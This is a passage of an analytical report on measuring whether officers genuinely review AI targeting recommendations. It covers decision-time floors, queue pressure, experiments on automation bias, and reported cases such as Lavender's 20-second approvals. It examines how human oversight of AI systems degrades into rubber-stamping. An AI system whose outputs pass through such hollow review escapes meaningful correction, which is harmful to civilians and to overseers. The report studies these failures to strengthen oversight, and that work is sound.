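| One officer reads the file for 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 |
| An analyst, a lawyer and a commander read it at the same time, 4 minutes each | 4 minutes | 12 |
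| The same three read it in turn, and it waits 25 minutes before the second and again before the third | 62 minutes | 12 |
| One officer keeps three proposals open at once for 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.3 |

An army could truthfully say that the proposal in the third row spent over an hour in review, even though fifty minutes of that time were spent waiting. Person-minutes can also mislead, because three people who read the same one-paragraph summary have seen no more evidence than one person who reads it.

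Software companies have run into the same problem with code review, in which one programmer must approve another's changes. Meta (2022) wanted to shorten the time changes spent in review, but worried that reviewers would respond by rubber-stamping them. So it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, to check that the time saved came from waiting and not from reviewing.

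Since then AI has made it much easier to write code than to review it. According to Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for*, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites industry figures from March 2026 in which the median review lasted more than five times as long as before, while the number of changes merged without review rose 31%. These figures are second-hand and concern a different kind of work, but they show that review times can lengthen while more work goes through unreviewed. A commander who sees average decision times rise should therefore first check whether the queue has grown.

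### The time needed to read the file

If an officer approves a proposal in less time than anyone would need to open and read the file, the officer did not read it in that time.

Suppose a target file contains a 400-word summary, three still images and a 40-second video clip. Reading the summary at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed, takes 100 seconds. Looking at each image for five seconds, playing the clip at normal speed and spending five seconds opening everything brings the total to 160 seconds. The 20 seconds in the earlier timeline is far less than this, as is the 1.2 seconds that doctors at one American insurer reportedly spent on each claim they refused.

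A fair calculation of the minimum review time has to allow for the fact that skilled officers know which line of a summary matters and can play a video at double speed. A better way to set the minimum would be to ask experienced officers to go through real files as fast as they can while still answering questions about them, and to take the quickest time that produced correct answers. Investigators would also need to know whether the officer had opened the file earlier.

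The minimum time needed for a careful decision also depends on how the screen presents information. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, compared with participants who got no explanation of the AI's prediction, those who got a written one took about four times as long over the second choice, and those who saw the same information as coloured highlights in the data took less than twice as long. An army that replaces written explanations with coloured maps should therefore expect shorter decision times, even if its officers are just as careful.

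A decision time above the floor proves much less than one below it, because the officer may have spent the time on something else. Forcing people to wait makes the record even harder to interpret. In the experiment *Is That Clear?*, published in 2026, the button for confirming that one had reviewed an AI's answer stayed locked for 20 seconds, so every recorded review lasted at least that long, whether or not the participant read the answer. *Is That Clear?* separately measured how long participants then spent evaluating the answer, on a page with no minimum time. A compulsory wait before an attack, such as the five seconds that one proposal would require, would likewise remove the very short times that reveal a careless operator.

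### Whether doubtful cases take longer

An average hides most of the information in a set of decision times. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the mean time for the second choice was 13.2 seconds but the median was 5.9, because a few people took minutes. A newspaper could describe the same group as careful or hasty depending on which figure it reported.

How an operator divides time between cases is more informative. An operator who examines proposals will usually need longer for a blurred image than for a clear one, while one who approves everything has no reason to. In the drift-diffusion model, making a picture half as clear, so that v falls from 2 to 1, raises the veteran's average time from 0.76 to 1.39 and the chance of error from 0.2% to 4.5%. Analysts could test real records by grading a sample of old proposals as clear or doubtful without seeing the decision times, then comparing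 the times for the two groups.

Decisions also improve when the time spent varies with the case. If the newcomer spent exactly 0.76 units on every proposal, the chance of error would be 19%. Stopping when sure takes the same time on average and reduces it to 12%. With a fixed time, the newcomer keeps examining some cases that are already settled and has to stop on others that are still open. A log in which every approval took between 18 and 22 seconds is therefore a bad sign, even if 20 seconds is a reasonable average.

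Comparing decision times on doubtful and clear cases can mislead in two ways. People may give up on the cases they find hardest and decide them quickly. They may also know too little to have doubts. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews tended to trust the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools, and one had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. An officer who cannot interpret a radar image may approve it faster than one who can. If an officer spends no longer on doubtful cases than on clear ones, the cause may be carelessness or a lack of training, and retraining would help only with the second.

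Refusals may also take longer for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, a gap that remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. But the 10.8 minutes include the time spent repairing the defect. Similarly, an officer who refuses a target may have to write a paragraph explaining why, so investigators should compare doubtful and clear cases among the approvals, where the paperwork is the same.

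### What happens when the queue grows

If operators slow down when few proposals are waiting and speed up when many are, the queue is setting the pace of review. Suppose a crew averages four minutes per proposal when five are waiting and 50 seconds when forty are. The longer queue has not made the targets easier to identify. In the drift-diffusion model, an operator who hurries lowers the threshold of evidence needed for a decision. If the newcomer, who has a 12% error rate, halves that threshold, decisions take less than a third of the time and the error rate rises to 27%.

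Decision times can fall for innocent reasons as a queue grows. Crews get faster with practice, and a long queue may consist of repeated sightings of the same convoy. Investigators can test for practice by checking whether times rise when the queue shrinks again, because a crew that has merely learned the job will stay fast. They can test for duplicates by comparing only proposals of the same type. If times still fall as the queue lengthens and rise as it shortens, pressure is by far the most likely cause.

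Sometimes arithmetic can show, without any log, that reviewers could not have read every file. Two officers on a 12-hour shift have 1,440 person-minutes between them if they never eat or talk. With 200 proposals, they can spend an average of at most 7.2 minutes on each. With 2,000, the maximum is 43 seconds. If each file takes at least 160 seconds to read, they can read no more than 540 of the 2,000, so at least 1,460 proposals received a decision from someone who had not read the file during that shift. A journalist can calculate the maximum average time per proposal from only the number of reviewers, the length of the shift and the number of proposals. The actual average is probably lower.

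### Other traces in the log

Computers can log more than the moment of approval, including which windows the officer opened, how far the officer scrolled and whether the video played to the end. These records matter even more in veto mode, where an attack that nobody stops has no decision time.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how well response time and acceptance rate reflect attention. They gave 55 students in a Java programming course an AI tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally inserted a deliberately wrong line. Students who spent longer on each suggestion failed somewhat fewer of these checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, about the strongest that chance would often produce among 55 people. The share of suggestions a student accepted with a single keystroke predicted failures far better, with a correlation of 0.73.

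The higher figure should be interpreted with care because it partly reflects the ceiling on the catch rate, since a student who refuses few lines cannot catch many wrong ones. Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks, though running code is normally a good habit. The researchers concluded that there is "no perfect measure" of responsible use.

*Looks Fine to Me* traced whether participants' checking led them to fix defects. In 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 (92%). They examined risks that actually arose from the task in 40, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35. They fixed it in 28 of the 71 tasks, two of them by other routes. A supervisor who logged only whether participants had done some checking would have concluded that oversight worked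 in 92% of tasks, although participants fixed the defect in only 39%.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, time without typing was a better sign of success than activity. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they did not, which fits the idea that they were reading and thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably separate success from failure. However, time without typing looks the same in the log whether a person is thinking or has left the desk. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with their other ratings. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, the rating was almost a full point higher, out of five, for the one they caught. That is a reason to compare an officer's times and habits with the same officer's usual ones, and to be wary of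 ranking officers against each other.

The most useful record is probably whether the officer opened the supporting material. If an officer could see the earlier images of a site only by clicking on them, and approved 500 attacks without a click, those images did not inform the decisions, however skilled or experienced the officer was. A click is weaker evidence that the officer studied the images, since anyone can click and look away.

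It also matters which material they opened. In one of the programming tasks, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example participants had been given would never have revealed the mistake, but a single test with a charge and an equal refund would have. Similarly, if an officer is shown a water tank labelled as a rocket launcher, and only last month's photograph shows a farmer filling it, the officer could study today's photograph for six minutes and still have no way of knowing that the label is wrong.

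## Experiments on people judging machine recommendations under time pressure

A targeting log records whether the operator accepted or rejected each recommendation, but rarely whether that decision was right. In an experiment, researchers choose in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how many wrong ones participants accept and how many correct ones they reject.

### Cadets identifying aircraft at West Point

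*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They had three features to check: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback on their answers, they completed ten rounds under time pressure. They had 10 seconds per picture in the first five, and 7 seconds in the last five, when more of the aircraft was hidden.

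After each answer, a "team member" offered a second opinion, and the cadet could keep the answer or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

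The comparison group was 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The main results come from the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
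| Coded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 8.3% figures both measure how often the cadets followed wrong advice. The 3.9% is their 20 mistakes divided by all 516 rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The 8.3% comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The model's margin of error runs from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

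The cadets' catch rate was below 91.7% (100% minus 8.3%), because in some of the remaining rounds the cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine and left it unchanged.

The 45% needs even more care, because the count of rejections seems to include every round in which correct advice left an answer unchanged, even when the person and the machine agreed from the start. If about half the rounds had correct advice, the civilians received it about 796 times and "rejected" it 718 times, or 90% of the time. But civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, so in roughly half of those 796 rounds the advice must have agreed with the answer they had already given.

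A rough correction assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. On that assumption, correct advice contradicted the civilians about 382 times, and they kept their answers about 304 times, or 80%. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they kept their answers about 30 times, or half. The time limit probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than in practice, which would raise the share they kept. But even if those answers were no more accurate than the civilians', the share would be about 77%.

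The cadets deferred less to wrong advice, and there is no sign that they rejected more correct advice. A group that was merely more suspicious of machines would have rejected more of both. The cadets seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, and people with that ability need not have a higher rejection rate than anyone else. The paper predicted that the cadets would show less algorithm aversion and reports the equal percentages as evidence against that. On the corrected figures, the prediction may have been right.

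### What moved the cadets, and what the test left out

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether it was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The civilians barely responded to either the testing status or the type of adviser. These rates are better for comparing groups than as absolute levels, since the same paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians.

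Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and given what the cadets knew, it was sensible to listen more to a tested adviser. But in this experiment the advice was right about half the time whichever label the adviser had. An officer who hears that new targeting software has passed its trials may also approve more of its proposals, including the wrong ones, which would lower the rejection rate without any change in the software.

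The paper suggests that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot establish this. Familiarity with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model separated cadets from civilians. The cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality and in the year they took the test, and they earned a small amount of course credit for taking part. They were volunteers from among the 529 invited.

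The participants were student cadets who knew that no weapon would fire. The experiment tested whether they followed bad advice, but could not test the other kind of automation bias, failing to act when the machine raises no alarm. It also cannot isolate the effect of time, because the shorter limit always came later in the test and with a more obscured picture. The cadets answered before they received any advice, whereas an operator in approval mode sees the machine's proposal first.

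### The same test in nine countries

The civilians came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn conducted with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which was later published in *International Studies Quarterly* (2024).

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. They scored background from factual questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. The probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who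 know a little about a subject to overrate what they know.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers on the machine's advice, whether the change was right or wrong. A drop from 25% to 16% is an improvement only if the people at the far end of the curve were turning down bad advice, and there is some evidence that they were. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half the changes made on an algorithm's advice were right for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. But everything the researchers measured, including background and practice scores, explained only about 2% of the variation in who switched, so a commander could not use a questionnaire like this to pick out reliable operators.

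People's confidence in their own judgment had a clearer effect. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers changed their answers more often after advice from a well-tested AI (about 20% of the time) than from an untested one (16%). A well-tested human analyst persuaded people about 24% of the time, regardless of their practice scores.

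The West Point results fit this pattern only loosely. Cadets had more background in AI than the civilians and followed wrong advice less, which is consistent with the downward part of the curve. But the West Point study modeled the effect of background as a straight line, which could miss a curve that rises and then falls.

### Missile operators with automated advice

Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, ran some of the earliest experiments on this question with realistic weapon tasks. The Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and a single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to divert to it, based on each missile's fuel, warhead and the value of its original target.

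Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, trained 64 engineering students for 90 minutes and gave each of them two such decisions on paper. Both came with a table of the missiles that could reach the target, and in one the table also had symbols ranking the three best choices, as a computer might. For half the students the top-ranked missile was the wrong one, because the computer's calculation left out a piece of intelligence from their briefing. Other students timed them with stopwatches.

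Students decided significantly faster with the recommendation than without it, but were no more accurate overall. Students who received a wrong recommendation gave significantly more wrong answers than students who received a right one, although they had the information needed to correct it in front of them.

The students also took no longer over a wrong recommendation than over a right one. An auditor who compared times on doubtful and clear cases would therefore have concluded that the group as a whole did not scrutinize the advice, which seems true of many of them. But decision times would not have helped the auditor spot individual mistakes, because the wrong decisions were neither unusually fast nor unusually slow. Each student made only one decision with advice, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned to distrust it.

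In response to the result, the designers removed the computer's recommendation about which missile to send, at least until they knew more about how operators would behave. The computer still worked out which missiles could reach a target.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested something close to veto mode. Twelve people, chosen for experience with drones, aircraft or the armed forces, each supervised four simulated armed drones. One version of the software armed and fired the weapons automatically, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to stop each action. In the other three versions, the operator had to arm and fire. Messages occasionally announced that a target was no longer on the list, and the operator had to prevent any attack on it.

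Each participant did one quiet session with 7 unexpected events and one busy session with 13. Participants destroyed one cancelled target in total during the quiet sessions and seven during the busy sessions. The busy session offered more chances to make this mistake, nominally three per person instead of two, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The error rate per nominal chance rose from about 4% to 19%.

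Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the veto version encouraged automation bias, because its users destroyed more cancelled targets than users of two of the other versions. That conclusion is weaker than the one about workload. Only three people used each version, and the difference was not statistically significant. Users of the most basic version, which had no automatic firing and only a text table to help them, also destroyed more cancelled targets, and automation bias cannot explain their mistakes. Users of the veto version scored highest on questions about what was happening at that moment, presumably because they had less to do, but they still let weapons fire at the wrong targets. An officer in veto mode may therefore understand the current situation well and still miss a cancellation.

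When overloaded in the busy session, some operators concentrated on two drones and ignored the others for a while. They did better than those who tried to watch all four, one of whom left a drone circling a target for almost five minutes before noticing.

### Whether less time means more deference

Several experiments support the intuition that people in a hurry rely more on machines. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 16 people, mostly MIT students, matched missiles to missions and could ask software for a plan. In one version they had five minutes to do this, while in the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to start again. Under this time pressure, the odds that they would use the software doubled, though with so few people the true increase could be anywhere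 from 16% to more than threefold.

Relying more on the software is not the same as being more biased, however. Its plans always met the essential requirements, though they were seldom the best, and participants' scores did not fall significantly under pressure. The participant who scored best in the pressured version accepted the software's plan as good enough, then improved it by changing a pair of missiles. Others refused to use a program they did not understand, and the experimenters had the impression that they suffered most when the orders changed. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been too flustered to think of it.

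Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image belonged to a tumour. They judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to a wrong estimate where they had been right unaided, a rate similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

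The time limit did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Across all cases, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI's estimate less.

A rejection rate would miss that change because the number of bad decisions stayed the same. The closest equivalent in targeting would be an officer who, when hurried, approves the same number of wrong attacks but also accepts the machine's larger bomb or its lower estimate of nearby civilians. Investigators would have to look at the size of the errors, and at whether officers modified recommendations as well as whether they refused them.

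Rosbach and colleagues cite some experiments in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and others in which it made them depend less, and they suspect that the effect depends on the task. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which is about computer advice in emergency medicine, offers a more specific explanation, that people short of time may stick with whichever judgement came first. It compares two earlier experiments. In one, people saw the AI's recommendation at the start, and hurried people tended to stay with it. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

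If that is right, the order of events matters as much as the number of seconds. In approval mode the operator sees the machine's recommendation first, so a hurried operator will tend to approve it. The West Point cadets gave their own answers first, so hurry should have favoured those answers, and the 8.3% probably understates how often the same cadets would let a wrong proposal through if it were already on the screen when they sat down. An army could reverse the order by hiding the software's label until the officer had recorded a judgement of the image, which would also supply the independent first answer that targeting logs usually lack. But this would slow decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment in which people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation first were quicker than people who saw it after deciding for themselves, and about as accurate.

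### Experiments that recorded both time and reliance

In recent experiments that measured both decision time and how closely people followed the machine's recommendations, slower people were not reliably harder to mislead.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more at stake took longer over their decisions and tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. This tendency was moderate in size and not firmly established, but it is enough to cast doubt on the assumption that an officer who feels the weight of a decision and spends longer on it will catch more mistakes. Someone afraid of getting it wrong may use the extra time to find reasons to agree with a machine that seems more expert.

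*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also read an explanation, in some cases one written to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower but no more accurate, though the slowdown varied widely from person to person. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, so the extra time was not spent waiting for text. Every group relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest among people who saw only the prediction.

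A system that presents a fluent paragraph arguing for each target may therefore increase both decision times and approvals of wrong targets. A commander who looked only at decision times would see the system as an improvement.

Some recorded decision time is spent finding things on the display. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared a small flat map with an augmented-reality view that let people see objects through walls. People took longer with the augmented-reality view, but the difference disappeared, at least for those working without AI, when the researchers subtracted the time spent locating the options. An officer's decision time on a cluttered screen can likewise include many seconds of searching for the right image, which an auditor could easily mistake for deliberation.

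### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest experiment with serving personnel. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", the reverse of what critics fear, especially when a strike was likely to harm many bystanders. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations, and the researchers say that people then evaluated them more thoughtfully.

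The aversion to AI advice in these experiments is hard to reconcile with press accounts of officers in Gaza approving targets in about 20 seconds. One reader of Schneier's page wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That is plausible, and participants in an experiment also have no quota or queue and do not have to justify refusing a strike to a superior. But the finding may still be accurate about what soldiers prefer. According to another reader's summary of the paper, the experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from human analysts, and the aversion was a preference for the humans. A soldier can prefer human analysts and still approve whatever the machine proposes when no analyst is available.

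It also matters which strikes the participants turned down, since soldiers who refuse sound and unsound recommendations alike are no better at noticing a mistake. An explanation that makes soldiers less averse to the AI helps them if it lets them see which recommendations are well founded. But if it only makes every recommendation more convincing, they will approve more of the bad ones too, and the results on persuasive explanations suggest that this can happen.

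A third possibility is that people under fire do not use the machine's advice at all. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which participants made ethical choices about lethal force on a battlefield while an AI system gave them information. The simulations suggest that people may give such information no weight, although researchers usually assume they give it at least some. An operator who ignores the machine could still reach the same conclusion alone and approve its proposal, and the log would record agreement.

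Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same disagreement outside the armed forces. They reviewed 37 experiments on AI help with analysing data. Even experiments with the same arrangement, in which the AI suggests an answer and an expert accepts or rejects it, gave conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias. Overloaded people sometimes follow the machine to save effort and sometimes stop using it for the same reason, and the researchers say nobody yet knows why people respond differently.

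These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things. The West Point test measured whether cadets changed their first answer, the Tomahawk test measured whether students chose correctly among missiles, and the Israeli study, if the reader's summary is right, measured whose advice soldiers preferred. Both the cadets and the Tomahawk students followed some bad advice they could have checked. The Israeli study's abstract does not report how often its participants did so.

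### When the machine is nearly always right

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machines that were wrong far more often than any army would accept. In both the West Point and Tomahawk experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and an operator who sees a mistake every few minutes has a reason to keep checking.

People check less when the machine gives them no reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator whose system has been right for three weeks has reasonably learned that checking is a waste of time.

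People searching X-rays of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. This prevalence effect works in the same direction, but it is a separate effect because it appears even when there is no adviser to trust. An operator looking for the rare wrong proposal from a very accurate machine would be subject to both effects, and the experiments described here cannot show how they combine.

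Laboratory catch rates are therefore probably too high. A cadet who lets through 8% of wrong advice when half the advice is wrong would probably let through a larger share if only 2% of the advice were wrong. The size of the increase is unknown, partly because it is hard to measure in practice. If 2% of the advice at West Point had been wrong, the 236 cadets would have seen about 47 mistakes in total over the ten rounds, or one for every five cadets. Showing each person ten mistakes at that rate would take 500 proposals per person, which is about an hour and a half of work with 10-second pictures and 22 hours with target files that take 160 seconds to read.

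## Decision times and rejections reported from military operations

Armies that use targeting software could calculate from their logs how long officers spend on each proposal and how many they reject, but they keep those logs secret. Outsiders have to rely on a few interviews, official statements about speed, and counts of strikes and deaths.

### Lavender's 20 seconds

The most quoted decision time in the debate is the roughly 20 seconds that one Israeli intelligence officer said he spent on each target before authorising a bombing. He said that he did dozens a day and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. His account is one of six from Israeli intelligence officers in *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which the magazine +972 published with its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers described software that rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed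 wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects.

The officer used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on an intercepted call could reveal a mistake within seconds. But the officers said the people Lavender typically marked by mistake included police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most of these could easily be men. If one in ten of the people marked by mistake was a woman, an officer who checked only the target's sex could catch at most a tenth of the mistakes, however long he listened.

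The reported error rate of 10% is better founded than most figures in this field. According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved it for general use. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that officers knew about the 10% error rate when they approved strikes.

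A random sample of 300 would put the true figure between roughly 7% and 13%. The definition of a mistake is a bigger problem than the sample size, because the staff checked only whether each person was linked to an armed group, by criteria that +972 Magazine calls lax. They did not check whether an attack on that person should go ahead, which also depends on how many relatives and neighbours were in the building. The share of proposals that should have been refused was therefore probably above 10%. If officers refused only the women, perhaps 1% of all names, then they wrongly approved at least 9% of all names.

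The army's rules on checking explain the officer's speed more simply than his workload does. According to the article, officers could adopt Lavender's lists with "no requirement to thoroughly check" the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but without them he could have spent 12 minutes on each target in a 12-hour shift. An officer who checks little because his superiors ask for little does not necessarily have automation bias, and training him to distrust the machine would not help much.

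The 20-second figure is best taken as credible testimony about how one officer worked during one period, and no one has shown that it was the average. The original article attributes it to one of six anonymous officers, although +972 Magazine's follow-up attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s story relies on the same witnesses and does not independently confirm what they said. The testimony is more credible because the officer was describing his own conduct and it reflected badly on him. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless Israel opens its systems to them.

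### Israel's reply and the refusals nobody has counted

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded on the evening the article appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a statement from the military's website in which the IDF said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that information systems are merely tools for analysts. Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets* also reported the IDF's statement that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions.

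Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* quotes the IDF's reply to the *Guardian*, in which the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that the output was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". If so, someone had to confirm the operatives. The IDF described what its directives require but did not say how long confirmation took. As Elliott points out, it did not explicitly deny the reported 20 seconds either.

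Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the process in more detail. By Elliott's account, they say that tools such as Lavender are only a very preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a machine-proposed target and send it back. This is the closest thing to a public rejection rate for Lavender or its sister system Gospel, which marks buildings, but it includes no number.

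Mimran's claim and the officer's could both be true. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. Officers spend 20 seconds on each name and reject 10 of the mistakes. Lawyers then reject 30 more, and 60 wrong attacks go ahead. The officer could honestly call himself a stamp even though the lawyers refused some attacks. But the lawyers can correct the officers' mistakes only if they also see evidence about whether each person is an operative. A lawyer who reads in the file that a man is a Hamas operative, and then weighs his importance against the number of neighbours at risk, may refuse many strikes without catching a mistaken identity.

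In a comment criticising Elliott's article, a former American military lawyer named Cox described taking part in thousands of reviews of target files, mostly prepared by people. Cox reported very often noticing problems that a less specialised reader would have missed. On "several occasions", according to Cox, raising them averted a strike that would certainly have caused civilian casualties. The averted strikes amount to well under 1% of the reviews, although some of the other problems may have led to changes or further checks.

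A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation of the Israeli military's use of AI reported a rule that human-gathered intelligence had to support a machine's prediction. Some later writers cite the investigation as evidence that the seconds-only account, in which a glance was the whole review, was probably wrong. The rule does suggest that people did some work before the officer's 20 seconds began. But the *Post* also reported that commanders loosened the rule at the start of the war, the period that +972's officers were describing. If both accounts are accurate, the human work behind a typical strike took longer than 20 seconds, but it shrank when the war began.

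### Thirty-six targets an hour

Critics also point to the pace of the bombing. Elliott cites Israel's announcements that its air force had dropped 2,000 munitions on 800 targets in the first 20 hours of the campaign, and 6,000 on 3,600 targets after 100 hours, an average of 36 targets an hour over the 100 hours. Mimran had called a maximum of 50 lawyers, working in rotation, a close estimate of the staff available for the war in Gaza. Elliott subtracts those who had not yet been mobilised or had other duties, divides the rest into shifts, and estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at once. He finds it implausible that so few could review targets diligently at that speed.

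The lawyers have more time for each target than he suggests. Ten people have 600 person-minutes in an hour, or almost 17 minutes for each of 36 targets. That is fifty times the officer's 20 seconds and about six times the 160 seconds it takes to read a file of the size imagined earlier. It is too short to investigate a building from scratch, but it is a reasonable time for checking a file that somebody else has prepared well.

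The same pace of 36 targets an hour is also compatible with almost no review, since one officer spending 20 seconds on each target would finish an hour's work in 12 minutes. The pace would prove that files went unread only if there were very few reviewers. Reading 36 files at 160 seconds each takes 96 minutes, so two people working without a break could keep up.

An average over 100 hours may overstate the time lawyers spent on each target, because air forces attack in waves. If 200 targets reached the ten lawyers in the hour before a raid, each target would get three minutes. The average may also understate the time spent on new targets. Some targets, such as known rocket-launching sites, had probably been approved before the war, and if half of the 3,600 needed no fresh legal judgement, the time for the rest would double to 33 minutes. Elliott answers that even an old target needs an up-to-date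 estimate of who is nearby. Cox replied that a lawyer does not have to see every file, especially in large-scale combat. That would explain how the IDF kept up its pace, but it would also mean that no lawyer reviewed some of the targets, so the average of 17 minutes would not apply to them.

A simpler reason not to use the pace to confirm the 20 seconds is that the two figures describe different weeks, and probably different kinds of target. The first 100 hours ended around 12 October 2023. Abraham dates the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and says that the army had used them only as an auxiliary tool before that.

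If reviewers really did spend 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's lists, a shortage of people is a weak excuse. Spending 17 minutes on each of the 37,000 people listed would take about 10,500 hours, which fifty analysts on 12-hour shifts could complete in under 18 days. An army that had mobilised hundreds of thousands of reservists could have found fifty analysts, although not all reservists would have had the necessary Arabic or training.

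### Maven and Avengers

The best-known figure for Maven also comes from a single person. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, quoted an American targeting specialist's estimate that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with the software, against 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Both averages are based on his own estimates, and "as many as" suggests that 80 was his rate in a good hour. They also include only approvals. If he refused another 20 proposals in the same hour, he averaged 36 seconds per decision.

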